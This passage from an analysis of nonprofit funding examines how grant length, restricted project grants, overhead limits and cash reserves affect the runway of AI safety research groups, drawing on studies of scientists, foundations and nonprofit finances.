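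This can fail if the funder can't tell from the first year whether the project is going well, or if the group doesn't survive the wait. A group with only one year of money has to apply in month four, so the funder may be judging a few months of work, much of it hiring. One commenter in Carey's discussion similarly complained about having to plan for something to show about six months into a one-year grant. If good researchers turn the job down because it might last only a year, the trial also makes the project less likely to succeed.

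A funder learns most from a one-year grant when the grantee is new and the work gives quick results. A new training course, for example, can show within months whether people finish it and find jobs in the field. The funder learns little from giving a one-year grant to a group that has published good research for six years, because that record already shows most of what another year would. It also learns little when the research problem is hard, because the work may look the same after a year whether or not the researchers are on the right track.

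Funders can also give grantees more certainty without making longer grants. One participant in the discussion thought that better relationships with funders would solve most of the problem, because a group that knows what it has to achieve can judge its own chances of renewal. This is right up to a point, since a group on one-year grants with a 95% chance of each renewal has a 90% chance of three full years of funding. But another participant answered that few grantees of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, knew what would earn them more funding or when they would get a decision. A funder can tell them both without committing money in advance, but a group signing a lease would still have to rely on an informal assurance.

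### What studies of scientists found

Carey's argument is mostly about people's lives and careers. Researchers have also studied whether longer funding leads to better science. The best-known comparison, in *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), is between scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, and similar scientists who relied on the NIH.

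HHMI typically appointed its investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It chose people instead of projects, so they could drop an idea that wasn't working. The first review was lenient, and how much a scientist had published in the first term had little bearing on renewal. Scientists who weren't renewed kept some funding for another two years while they looked for other support. NIH grants of the time lasted three to five years, paid for specified projects, and were harder to renew after a failure.

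About 15% of investigators lost their appointment after the first term. An investigator with a five-year term therefore had roughly an 85% chance of being funded for ten years. A group on one-year grants with an 80% chance of each renewal would have a 13% chance of being funded for that long.

The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would make its support look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

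By this method, HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They moved into newer topics, and their work overlapped less with what they had done earlier. The extra failures are some evidence that HHMI did more than pick strong scientists, because good selection alone would be less likely to increase failures.

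The two groups did about equally well for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that reviewed them after one year, or even three, would have seen no sign of a benefit.

It is much less clear how much of this came from the length of the funding. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, more freedom and better feedback, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Nintil also argues that even if the awards caused the success, we wouldn't know whether to credit the amount of money or the prospect of having it for longer. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway.

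In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors about hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 large US research institutions and got 4,175 usable responses. This was only about 3%, but respondents looked similar to non-respondents in their publications and grants.

In the first experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), then picked from a list of five the two most important changes it would make possible. Longer grants made professors less interested in working faster. By the study's estimates, tripling a grant's length would lower the share choosing speed by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 36%. Longer grants also made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but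 only if they had tenure. Grants that differed by a more realistic 15–30% shifted these choices by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

The second experiment measured how much money professors would give up for more time. An anonymous donor offered two grants, one longer than the other. The professor saw the size of the shorter grant and named the size at which the longer one would be equally attractive. Unspent money would be lost when either grant ended. Myers and Tham described the value of a grant with this formula, where A is the amount and D is the number of years:

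Value = A^γ × D^(1−γ), multiplied by a constant for each person

γ runs from 0, where only the time matters, to 1, where only the money does. The estimate was 0.77, so professors valued 1% more money more than three times as much as 1% more time. An average professor would give up about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant to spend the rest over four and a half years instead of three and a half.

The professors were deciding how long to stretch a fixed sum, so this doesn't show that grant length matters little to researchers. Stretching the sum would cut the average grant from about $223,000 a year to about $161,000. A nonprofit asking for three years instead of one normally wants the same amount each year, and so three times the total. The experiment didn't measure how much a nonprofit would value that.

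In 2015, the NIH offered a real trade of this kind, with new grants that were about 30% longer but reduced total funding by 10–20%. Some scientists were glad to have the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

Professors also have much less to lose when a grant ends than researchers at grant-funded nonprofits, whose whole salary may depend on grants. The professors surveyed earned $157,000 on average, of which about $25,000 depended on grants, and 59% had tenure. Myers and Tham predicted, and found, that people who dislike risk or have trouble raising money elsewhere care more about grant length. Many AI safety groups probably care more about it too. But even the fifth of professors who cared most about grant length would have given up only about $71,000 for an extra year.

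The result about tenure is harder to apply, because nobody at a typical AI safety nonprofit has tenure. Longer grants might therefore not lead to bolder research there, or a three-year grant might have some of the effect on staff that tenure has on a professor. I think it probably would if the nonprofit uses the grant to offer longer contracts, and probably wouldn't if it keeps hiring people for a year at a time.

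The findings about laboratory staff apply best to AI safety nonprofits. Technicians and postdoctoral researchers depend on grants in much the same way as a nonprofit's employees do, and they left when the money was late. The percentages won't be the same, since AI safety researchers may find other jobs more easily than biologists and so may leave more quickly. The HHMI results give weaker support for long grants to nonprofits, because they come from exceptional scientists with university posts, and even the less successful grants in that comparison lasted three to five years.

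### What AI safety funders give

The median grant at the institutions in Myers and Tham's survey lasted three years. Most AI safety grants are shorter. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal or expansion possible if the project went well.

Some grants are longer. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2.16 million over three years, or $720,000 a year. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Coefficient Giving also recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

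The table puts these beside some of Coefficient's smaller grants from before its change of name.

| Grant or call | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance call, January 2026 | Varies | 1–2 years | $0.2–2m |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Over $70m | 2 years | Over $35m |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68m | 3 years | About $23m |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | $2.16m | 3 years | $0.72m |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3m | 2 years | $1.5m |
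| Mila | $2m | 2 years | $1m |
| Tony Blair Institute | $0.64m | 2 years | $0.32m |
| Center for AI Safety (final grant) | $1.87m | About 1 year | $1.87m |
| FABRIC (final grant) | $0.58m | About 1 year | $0.58m |

The last five rows come from two batches of public grant announcements, one including Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila, a Canadian research institute, and the other including its grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation. Together the batches contain 14 entries on AI or other catastrophic risks, and none of them lists a length of three years or more. Six were two-year grants. Two were "exit grants", which gave the Center for AI Safety and FABRIC about one year of funding as Coefficient ended its support. The other six entries don't give a length.

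This small, non-random sample suggests that two years was the usual length when Coefficient stated one. Some of the other grants were probably shorter. ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research, received support in July 2024 and another grant by May 2025, so it may have been funded about a year at a time. The exit grants give a group a year's warning, which is enough time to apply elsewhere and still close properly if it starts looking soon.

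Coefficient has since begun making much larger grants, partly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, but the announcement doesn't specify how long the money should last.

Large grants let a group plan further ahead, but they also raise the amount it will need next time. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support has gone from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and will still have to pay for it when the grant ends. Redwood's grant averages over $35 million a year, more than half of what Manifund expects SFF to give to all its grantees in 2026. If Coefficient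 did not renew, very few other funders could take over.

A two-year grant of this size can also leave a nonprofit much less than two years before it has to reapply, because Coefficient usually takes four to six months to investigate a multi-year grant. If Redwood depended entirely on this grant, spent it evenly and needed three months of money to shut down, it would have to begin its next application about 15 months after the grant started, allowing six months for the investigation. On the same assumptions, Epoch would have 27 months.

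The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, doesn't promise support for any particular number of years in its 2026 terms, and past grantees who reapply go back to evaluators who may be new to their work. SFF also generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Groups therefore don't have to report to SFF, but good work in the first year may not help much with a second application. A group would be wise to treat an SFF grant as a one-time gift and decide for itself how long to make the money last.

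SFF also can't predict the size of its next round very well. It expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds in 2026, then recommended $63 million in the main round alone. An equally large error in the other direction would have left many applicants without money they had hoped for.

The Long-Term Future Fund had even less room to make long commitments, and at one point was raising money to cover only its next six months of grants. For its early 2025 round, it asked for applications by February 15, promised decisions by March 31 and expected to pay most grants by the end of April. But a commenter on its announcement (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) noticed that the application page ruled out grants ending after August 31, 2025. If that limit still applied when the decisions came out, someone paid at the end of April could have had only four months of funded work ahead.

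A three-year grant at $150,000 a year would use nearly half of the Transformative AI Fund's starting money. Until the fund raises much more, a new group that wants three years of funding will probably have to find most of it elsewhere.

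## Restricted grants and general operating support

A longer grant helps a group plan only for the costs that the grant is allowed to cover. The runway calculations above assumed that the group could spend its whole $2.4 million on anything. But many grants can be spent only on a named purpose, so a group with a large bank balance may have very little it can use for rent.

### How a restriction works

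Only a funder can restrict money, which it does in the grant agreement. If the group spends the money on another purpose, the funder can usually demand it back, and in the United States a state attorney general can go to court to enforce the terms of a charitable gift. Reserves set aside by a board are not restricted in this sense, because the board can reverse its decision at the next meeting.

The restricted money often sits in the same bank account as everything else, so the group keeps the two apart in its books. US nonprofits report their net assets (what they own minus what they owe) in two parts, with and without donor restrictions. When the group spends $75,000 on the named project, its accountant releases the restriction by moving $75,000 from the restricted part to the unrestricted part, where it offsets the project's bills. Until the group does the work, the money stays restricted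 and can't go towards anyone else's salary. Most of MIRI's restricted money became free on a known date, but a group can't just wait for a purpose restriction to end.

A nonprofit normally records an unconditional grant as income in the year the funder promises it. A two-year project grant can therefore produce a large surplus in the first year's accounts and a deficit in the second's, even if the group spends the same amount every month.

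Suppose $1.8 million of our group's $2.4 million is restricted to one project, which costs $75,000 a month. The other $600,000 has to cover the remaining $125,000 a month for the director, the office and all the other research.

| | Project money | General money | Whole bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1.8m | $0.6m | $2.4m |
| Monthly spending | $75,000 | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| Apparent runway | 24 months | 4.8 months | 12 months |
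| Left after 4.8 months | $1.44m | nothing | $1.44m |

The group's bank balance appears to cover 12 months of spending, but its unrestricted money runs out in under five. At that point the group still has $1.44 million and a project with 19 months of funding, but no money it can use to pay the director or the rent.

This changes when the group must apply for more. A funding decision takes five months and closing requires three months of spending, so the group seemed to have four months left to apply. On the general money alone, it should have applied 3.2 months ago, and its planning horizon is 1.8 months instead of nine. Both figures assume the project grant will pay its share of the closing costs. If it won't, all $600,000 must come from the general money, which is just enough for the group to close properly on the first day.

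Another $600,000 of general support would double the general runway to 9.6 months, while the same amount restricted to the project would leave it at 4.8 months. Borrowing from the project money until the next grant arrives would probably break the agreement, and if the next grant didn't come, the group could neither repay the money nor finish the project. Asking the funder to loosen the terms is much safer, provided the director asks while there is still time to cut spending if the funder refuses.

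### What a project grant leaves unpaid

A project with its own grant usually still uses some of the group's general funds. Direct costs belong to one project, such as the salary of a researcher who works only on it. Indirect costs, often called overhead, cover things that several projects share, such as rent and bookkeeping. Many funders limit the share of a grant that can go to indirect costs. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) sets the limit at 10% for the whole project, or $100,000 of a $1 million award.

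Actual indirect costs are often much higher. In *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy*, Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and Prasad (2016) examined the financial records of 20 well-known nonprofits for the consultancy Bridgespan. Indirect costs ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40% overall and 63% for research laboratories. The table applies these rates to a $1 million award that covers $900,000 of direct costs and $100,000 of indirect costs.

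| Real indirect costs as a share of direct costs | Amount | Left for the group to find |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (lowest of the 20) | $189,000 | $89,000 |
| 40% (median) | $360,000 | $260,000 |
| 63% (median research laboratory) | $567,000 | $467,000 |
| 89% (highest) | $801,000 | $701,000 |

An AI safety group is probably nearer the top of this table than the bottom. The nonprofit at 89% was a biomedical laboratory with expensive buildings and equipment, whereas an AI safety group can often rent its computing and charge it to the project. The table also shows average costs, and a group with empty desks can take on another project without paying more rent. On the other hand, the study left out the cost of fundraising.

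A restricted grant can therefore shorten a group's general runway. Suppose our example group wins a one-year, $1 million grant for a second project, with a 10% limit on indirect costs, and its indirect costs rise by the median 40% of the new direct costs. Its bank balance rises to $3.4 million, but it has to find another $260,000 over the year, or about $21,700 a month, for indirect costs the grant doesn't cover. Its general runway falls from 4.8 months to 4.1.

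Administering a grant can by itself cost more than the funder allows for overhead. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes a Bridgespan client that spent about 31% of the value of a government grant on administering it, though the funder had allowed 13% for indirect costs.

### The starvation cycle

Gregory and Howard tried to explain why nonprofits keep accepting such terms. They argued that funders start with unrealistic ideas of what it costs to run an organization. Nonprofits feel pressure to match those ideas, so they spend too little on things like computers and training and report less overhead than they have. Funders see the low figures and conclude that their expectations were reasonable. If only one nonprofit reports honestly, it may lose funding to the others, so Gregory and Howard wanted funders to act first.

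Their most direct evidence came from four American charities for young people, which reported overhead of 13–22% but actually spent 17–35%. They also cited a review of more than 220,000 tax filings in which over a third of the organizations reported no fundraising costs. That is hard to believe, but it is stronger evidence that misreporting is widespread than that it harms anyone.

Later research supports parts of the argument. Lecy and Searing's *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* found in 25 years of data that reported overhead had clearly fallen, with deep cuts in administrative expenses. Some of the fall may be relabelling, since reported overhead also falls when a charity counts more of its finance director's time as program work. A study of US arts organizations from 2008 to 2018, also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, found that results improved as the share spent on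 overhead rose, up to a point, and then got worse.

It is less clear how much financial weakness project grants cause. In *Momentum for Change*, Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and colleagues (2019) studied the 274 nonprofits most often funded in common by the 15 largest US foundations. More than half had run a deficit in at least two of the previous five years, and 40% had less than three months of reserves. The researchers mainly blame project grants, which make up over three-quarters of US foundation giving. But about half of the US nonprofits in NFF's 2025 survey had similarly little cash. The two surveys used slightly different measures in different years, but they give no sign that the big foundations' grantees were worse off than other nonprofits.

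Funders also sometimes make up the shortfall informally. The 2016 Bridgespan study found that seven of ten grantees of one major foundation had received extra support to get around the foundation's limit on indirect costs. Foundation staff may help a grantee relabel indirect costs as direct ones, or add a separate general grant. This helps, but some chief executives reported spending up to 40% of their time on the problem, and a new group that doesn't know its funder well is less likely to benefit.

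A more open solution is for project grants to pay their full share of indirect costs. At a rate of 40%, our group's project would contribute $30,000 a month, and the general runway would rise from 4.8 months to 6.3. But the project would use up its $1.8 million in 17 months instead of 24, unless the funder gave more. Full payment makes the group safer, but a funder with a fixed budget can support fewer projects.

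The Bridgespan consultants preferred this approach to a general switch to operating grants. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues argued that unrestricted money doesn't necessarily make an organization stronger if its managers don't know what their essential functions cost. The warning is fair, but a small research group can work out its rent and its bookkeeper's salary fairly easily, and usually has more trouble finding a funder willing to cover them.

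### Why funders restrict grants

The OECD's *No strings attached* (2024) explains why funders restrict grants. It treats a grant as a contract between a funder that wants certain results and a grantee that knows far more about how the work is going. The funder may pick the wrong grantee, or pick a capable one that then spends the money on its own priorities. The funder reduces the second risk by specifying what the money is for.

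Restrictions are most attractive when results are hard to measure, an argument that draws on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If a funder wants several things but rewards only the one it can measure, the grantee tends to neglect the others. For example, a funder that rewards a group for publishing papers may get less of the careful private advice to governments that it also wanted. In such cases, limiting what a grantee may do can work better than rewarding performance.

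On this reasoning, AI safety funders have strong grounds for restricting grants. A funder can check that a group worked on hacking tests, but it may take years to learn whether the tests made anyone safer. But the restriction controls only the subject of the work. A weak researcher can keep to that subject as easily as a good one, so the funder still has to judge quality separately.

The alternative is to let the grantee do the work and reward success with another grant, an idea the OECD takes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. This gives the funder less control over a long grant, so a funder that gives three years of unrestricted funding at once needs a lot of confidence in the grantee from the start.

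Having several funders can make restrictions more likely. If one funder cares about model testing and another about policy, each has a reason to restrict its grant to that work so that its money doesn't pay for the other's priority. The OECD suggests that funders could agree on shared aims and pool their money, but notes that nobody has studied whether this leads to more flexible grants.

It predicts that core support will be more common when a grantee has a narrow focus, an established relationship with the funder, a well-known name or a base in the same country. These predictions are mostly untested, but the one about focus makes sense. A nonprofit that only tests AI models for hacking ability has few ways to spend money outside the funder's interests, so a restriction adds little. An unrestricted gift to a university could pay for almost anything, so a donor who wants it to fund AI safety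 research has to specify that.

Of 64,948 grants that 180 foundations made for international development from 2016 to 2019, 16% were flexible, and these made up 19% of the money. Nongovernmental organizations were most likely to receive them, while universities and research institutes rarely did. The OECD identified many of these grants by phrases like "core support" in their descriptions, so it probably missed some described in other words.

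In a separate sample of 20 large foundations, flexible grants rose from about 5% of giving in 2000 to 20% in 2021, but a few foundations account for most of the increase. The Ford Foundation's share reached 80%, and MacKenzie Scott's foundation gives only unrestricted grants.

Good Ventures, which pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, began in 2011 with flexible grants to a few organizations and gave mostly earmarked money as it grew. The OECD explains this shift by arguing that early grants build up an organization so that it can later absorb money for specific purposes. It also found that foundations with large budgets and many grantees tend to give less flexibly, perhaps because their staff can't know every grantee well. The figures for Good Ventures cover all its causes, and its AI grants include general support, such as FAR.AI's three-year grant in 2024.

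A funder can also restrict a grant loosely. If the agreement covers "research on AI and hacking" instead of one named test, our group can move people between tests without asking permission, and the funder still knows roughly what it is paying for.

Restrictions may also bring in money that would otherwise go elsewhere. The OECD cites a study by Helms, Scott and Thornton, who found that nonprofits raised more when donors could restrict their gifts. A group that refused all restricted grants could have more freedom over its spending but afford fewer staff.

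### The Hartford Foundation's operating grants

The Hartford Foundation for Public Giving, which funds nonprofits in and around Hartford, Connecticut, tracked its grantees' finances after it began giving general support. Its regular project grants usually lasted three years and shrank each year. In 2013 it added unrestricted grants that stayed level for three years, and set aside $1.5 million for them, or about 5% of its grant budget. *A Community Foundation's Experience Implementing and Evaluating General Operating Support* (Riemer, Frank and colleagues, 2017) describes the results.

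The foundation required applicants to have a current strategic plan, stable leadership and success with an earlier grant. It preferred those that also had no deficits in the past three years and at least three months of expenses in reserve. In the first round, 39 organizations showed interest, 11 submitted qualifications, seven received invitations to apply and three got grants. Two more got grants in the second round. The foundation later relaxed the financial criteria because they had excluded many well-managed organizations that could have benefited.

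All five grantees ran surpluses in the year of the award and the year after, and none took on new debt. Unrestricted net assets rose by 30–40% at four of the five. Four met or exceeded the target of 90 days of cash, and the fifth went from 19 days to 55. One grantee, Mercy Housing and Shelter, created a fund to cover gaps in government payments without loans or layoffs.

We can't tell from the evaluation how much of this the grants caused, because it had no comparison group and the foundation had chosen organizations that were already stable. The grants were also small, at roughly 2–8% of each grantee's annual budget. The largest grant, $375,000, would raise unrestricted net assets of $1.25 million by 30% only if the grantee saved all of it. Most grantees also hired staff, so other income probably helped. Riemer and colleagues, who worked for the foundation and the consultancy it had hired,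 agree that the grants weren't the only cause.

The evaluation also can't separate the effect of lifting restrictions from the effect of level payments, since the new grants differed from the old ones in both ways. It does show that organizations with flexible money didn't simply spend it all, as a wary donor might fear. The foundation was satisfied enough to give every grantee in the first cohort a second operating grant.

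The application took longer than those for other grants because the foundation had to assess the whole organization instead of one project. Some potential applicants heard how demanding it was and did not apply. A small group with little runway may be able to get a project grant sooner, even if it needs general support more.

### What AI safety funders pay for

Some open calls for AI safety proposals offer general support alongside project grants, but others pay only for projects.

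| Call | What it pays for | Length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance (closed January 2026) | Projects, training and general support | Usually 1–2 years at first | $0.2–2m a year |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety (2025) | Projects, research expenses, new groups and general support | 0.5–2 years for projects | Typically $50,000–5m |
| Schmidt Sciences (2026) | Projects | 1–3 years | Up to $5m or more |
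| Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) | Projects | 1–2 years | Up to $1m |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project (first round) | Projects | 4–6 months | £50,000–1m, sometimes more |

In its governance call, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for projects, because general support requests are broader and harder to assess. It expected a group's plans to resemble what the group had already done well, and advised groups that were changing direction to apply for a project grant instead. The call therefore favored groups that were unlikely to need the flexibility of general support soon, though a group that received it could still change course later. The technical call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), offered general support to existing research nonprofits and set a higher standard for new ones.

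The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gives general support. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 to the Agent Foundations Field Network for "General support of Technical Research". A grant like this could pay the rent that a project grant won't, but relying on SFF for monthly bills is risky because its rounds are slow and unpredictable.

The project calls differ in how much overhead they cover. Schmidt Sciences applies its 10% limit on overhead to all applicants and to projects it funds through the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says it gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim overhead at 20% of labor costs or calculate their own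 figure for AISI to review. For a project that spends most of its money on salaries, the 20% option usually covers more overhead than Schmidt's limit allows.

AISI's other rules show how tightly a funder can restrict a grant. AISI pays for staff time only if a full audit trail supports it, and it won't pay for training, contingency costs or efforts to seek further funding. A group funded entirely by such grants would have no money for emergencies or for staff to write its next application.

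The timing of payments also matters. UK AISI used to pay one set of project grants on completion and now pays them monthly in arrears, to help smaller organizations with cash flow. If our group ran a six-month project at $75,000 a month, it would have to advance $450,000 under the old rule, three-quarters of its general money. Under the new rule, it would advance only a month or two of costs.

Project calls suit work that researchers can describe in advance. Schmidt Sciences lists vague methods ("we will explore…") among the common reasons proposals fail. Rejecting vague methods is reasonable for a funder comparing many applications, but it counts against researchers who don't yet know which approach will work. Project calls also suit university researchers, whose employer already provides an office and often a salary. Universities typically charge the US government 45% or more for indirect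 costs on campus, so a 10% limit doesn't cover their indirect costs either, but they have other income to make up the difference.

General support suits work that can't be scheduled in advance. A policy group may need to answer a government's question within days, and a testing group may want to keep its engineers between projects so that it can examine a new model as soon as a company releases it. Both need existing staff with time to spare, and that spare time is hard to justify in a project budget.

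New groups have the most trouble. They usually have to start with project grants, which Apart Research also found easier to raise than general support. To qualify for general support under Coefficient's governance call, a group needed a solid record and evidence of good financial management, including "appropriate runway". Project grants can help a new group build that record, but they also reduce its runway if they don't cover its indirect costs. A new group should therefore include the cost of shared staff in the project budget wherever the rules allow it, as AISI's rules do for project managers. It should also work out how much general money a grant will use up before accepting it.

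## How reserves are built and how funders regard them

A nonprofit with some unrestricted savings can keep paying people when a grant renewal comes late, and can close properly if the renewal never comes. But nonprofits usually build reserves slowly, and some funders then view those reserves unfavorably.

### Where reserves come from

Most reserves come from unrestricted surpluses, which a group builds by spending less general money than it takes in. Suppose our group, which spends $200,000 a month, ends each year with a surplus equal to 5% of its spending, or $120,000. It would need five years to save three months of expenses and ten years to save six.

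That assumes the group never grows. If its spending rises each year, the same savings cover fewer months. The table shows how much of the coming year's spending the group's savings would cover, ignoring interest.

| Yearly growth in spending | After 5 years | After 10 years | The most it could ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | No limit |
| 10% | 2.3 months | 3.7 months | 6 months |
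| 20% | 1.8 months | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 1.0 month | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

The limit on reserves is 12 months multiplied by the surplus rate and divided by the growth rate. A group that grows by 20% a year and saves 5% can therefore never build more than three months of reserves. Small surpluses would add almost nothing to the months of reserves held by a group growing as fast as Epoch AI.

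Project grants make saving harder still. If a restricted grant covers $75,000 of our group's monthly costs, the whole surplus has to come from its other income. Saving $120,000 a year would then require a surplus equal to 8% of its general spending.

A gift made specifically for reserves builds them much faster. A single donation of $600,000 would give the group three months of reserves at once. The Mellon Foundation's *Operating Cash Reserve and Phase III of Financial Assessment* is a grant of this kind, for a permanent revolving reserve, which a nonprofit draws on and then repays.

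A group can also save what is left over from a grant, if the funder allows it. If a project with a $1 million grant costs $900,000, the remaining $100,000 would pay for half a month of our group's work. Coefficient Giving normally wants leftover restricted money back, and many government funders have similar rules. In 2020 the lender Nonprofit Finance Fund reviewed hundreds of applications from New York nonprofits for emergency loans. Many applicants lacked reserves, and the fund's *COVID-19 & Cash Reserves* (2020) partly blames government funders that required them to spend every dollar.

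Such rules can also waste money. Stephanie Hull, who runs the youth charity Girls Inc., wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *It's Time to End Nonprofits' Hand-to-Mouth Way of Life* (2020) that even well-budgeted projects often have money left near the end. She said managers typically spend it on extra supplies or short-term staff because they would otherwise lose it, and she wanted funders to consider letting grantees save it instead.

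Grantees who can keep unspent money might ask for more than they need, or leave a job unfilled to save the salary. A funder could limit this risk by letting a group keep at most, say, 10% of a grant, and only after it has finished the agreed work.

### How much is enough

The usual benchmark for reserves is three months of expenses, which the Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup's *Maintaining Nonprofit Operating Reserves* (2008) recommends as a minimum. The workgroup counted only unrestricted money, left out the value of buildings and equipment, and measured reserves at their lowest point of the year.

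That last detail matters a lot for groups that depend on grants. Suppose our group has $600,000 in reserve and receives $2.4 million for the year on January 1. It then has $3 million in the bank, which looks like 15 months of spending. By December 31 it has spent the year's income and only the $600,000 is left. The group exactly meets the three-month benchmark, but a funder who sees only the January balance might think it is rich.

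The workgroup called three months a starting point and said the right amount beyond that depends on the organization. It was adamant that outsiders shouldn't use its ratio to compare nonprofits or judge how worthy they are.

In *How I Learned to Love Cash Reserves*, Kate Barr goes further and calls a single standard a myth. Barr, who led the nonprofit finance organization Propel Nonprofits until 2023, argues that organizations need different amounts of cash and that saving three months of expenses is neither practical nor desirable for some. She had earlier suggested that one or two months could be enough for a group with steady income, partly because she doubted that idle cash was a good use of money. The recession of 2008–09 persuaded her to take some of this back, but she still thinks each group should set its own target.

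The Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup's *Operating Reserve Policy Toolkit for Nonprofit Organizations* (2010) offers a rough way to decide how large a reserve should be. A board lists what could disrupt the group's income, such as dependence on one or two large donors, and what would stop the group from cutting its spending quickly, such as a long lease. If neither income nor spending looks risky, three months of reserves may be enough. If one does, the toolkit suggests three to six months, and if both do, at least six.

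Under this method, many AI safety groups should hold reserves of six months or more, because they often depend on one or two funders and can't cut spending quickly if they have offered two-year contracts or signed a long lease. The method is crude, though, because it mostly counts risks without accounting for how likely each one is or how much it would cost.

A group can get a more useful reserve figure by adding the months it waits for a funding decision to the months of spending it needs to wind down. For our group, that is five months plus three, or eight months, whereas a three-month reserve would pay only for closing.

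### How much nonprofits hold

Most surveys find that around half of US nonprofits fall short of three months.

| Nonprofits studied | Date of figures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3,154 in Washington, D.C. | 2003 | 48% below three months, including 17% with negative reserves |
| US panel with 460,437 observations | 1998–2003 | 39% with no reserves or negative reserves |
| More than 2,500 in the Washington area | 2006 | Median of 2.1 months; 57% below three months |
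| 2,206 across the US | 2024 | 52% with three months of cash or less |
| Washington-area survey | Published in 2026 | 48% below two months |

The first row comes from the workgroup's own analysis of tax filings. The 2006 figures come from a study by the Urban Institute, a research organization. The Meyer Foundation paid for the study and summarized it in *New Report Finds DC Area's Nonprofits Lack Funds to Weather Economic Crisis* (2009). Probably 28% of all the nonprofits had no reserves at all, though the summary can be read as saying 28% of those with less than three months of reserves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Finds Washington-Area Charities Dangerously Low on Cash* (2009) puts the share at nearly half of those with less than three months, which is about 28% of all the nonprofits.

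In the Washington area, larger nonprofits were more likely to have less than three months of reserves. Nationally, Calabrese's *Running on Empty* found that size was not an important predictor of reserves. An AI safety group that grows from eight people to eighty may therefore be no better protected.

The panel study, *Financial factors that influence the size of nonprofit operating reserves* (Grizzle, Sloan and Kim, 2015), is much larger and covers the whole country. It found that older and more profitable organizations held more in reserve, while those with more debt or more donations held less. The 39% in the table comes from *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* (Sloan, Charles and Kim, 2016). Its interviews with nonprofit executives found that their view of their own reserves often didn't match the ratio researchers calculate from tax filings. Some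 executives counted an endowment, the ability to borrow, a sister foundation or a network of donors as a substitute, so the 39% may overstate how many groups had nothing to fall back on. But donors are a poor substitute for cash if they run short of money when the group does.

The 2024 figures come from the latest NFF survey, reported in *Essential, Enduring, and Under Strain* (Miller, Talansky and Deshmukh, 2025). The share of nonprofits with three months of cash or less fell to 39% in 2021, when many funders had become more generous and flexible, then rose back to 52% by 2024. The better funding after 2020 didn't leave most of the 163 nonprofits that took part in both the 2022 and 2025 surveys with lasting savings. Among them, the share with at least six months of cash fell from 36% to 26%, and the share running a deficit rose from 13% to 37%, so the change isn't only due to different nonprofits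 answering each survey.

The survey measures cash, some of which may be restricted. In the same survey, 66% of respondents had a separate reserve fund, but only 47% of those with budgets under $250,000 did. In the Center for Nonprofit Advancement's *Nonprofit Organizational Health Study 2026* (2026), the source of the last row, two-thirds of Washington-area respondents considered stable funding their biggest operational challenge.

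None of these studies looked at AI safety groups separately. But they show that many ordinary nonprofits miss the three-month target, so a young research group with only two months of reserves is not unusually careless.

### Whether reserves protect programs

Barr analyzed a survey by the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits and found that 65% of groups with little or no reserves had cash flow problems in 2009, during the recession. These groups were also more likely than others to have cut budgets, jobs, pay and benefits, and less likely to have expanded services as demand grew. She warned that the lack of reserves might not be the cause, since a well-managed group is more likely both to save money and to handle a recession well.

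The Urban Institute's study has a similar problem. Nearly one in six of the Washington-area nonprofits that filed tax returns in 2000 had apparently closed or become very small by 2006. These groups had held smaller reserves and depended more on private contributions than the survivors. But a failing group often spends its savings before it closes, so their low reserves may have been a result of their trouble.

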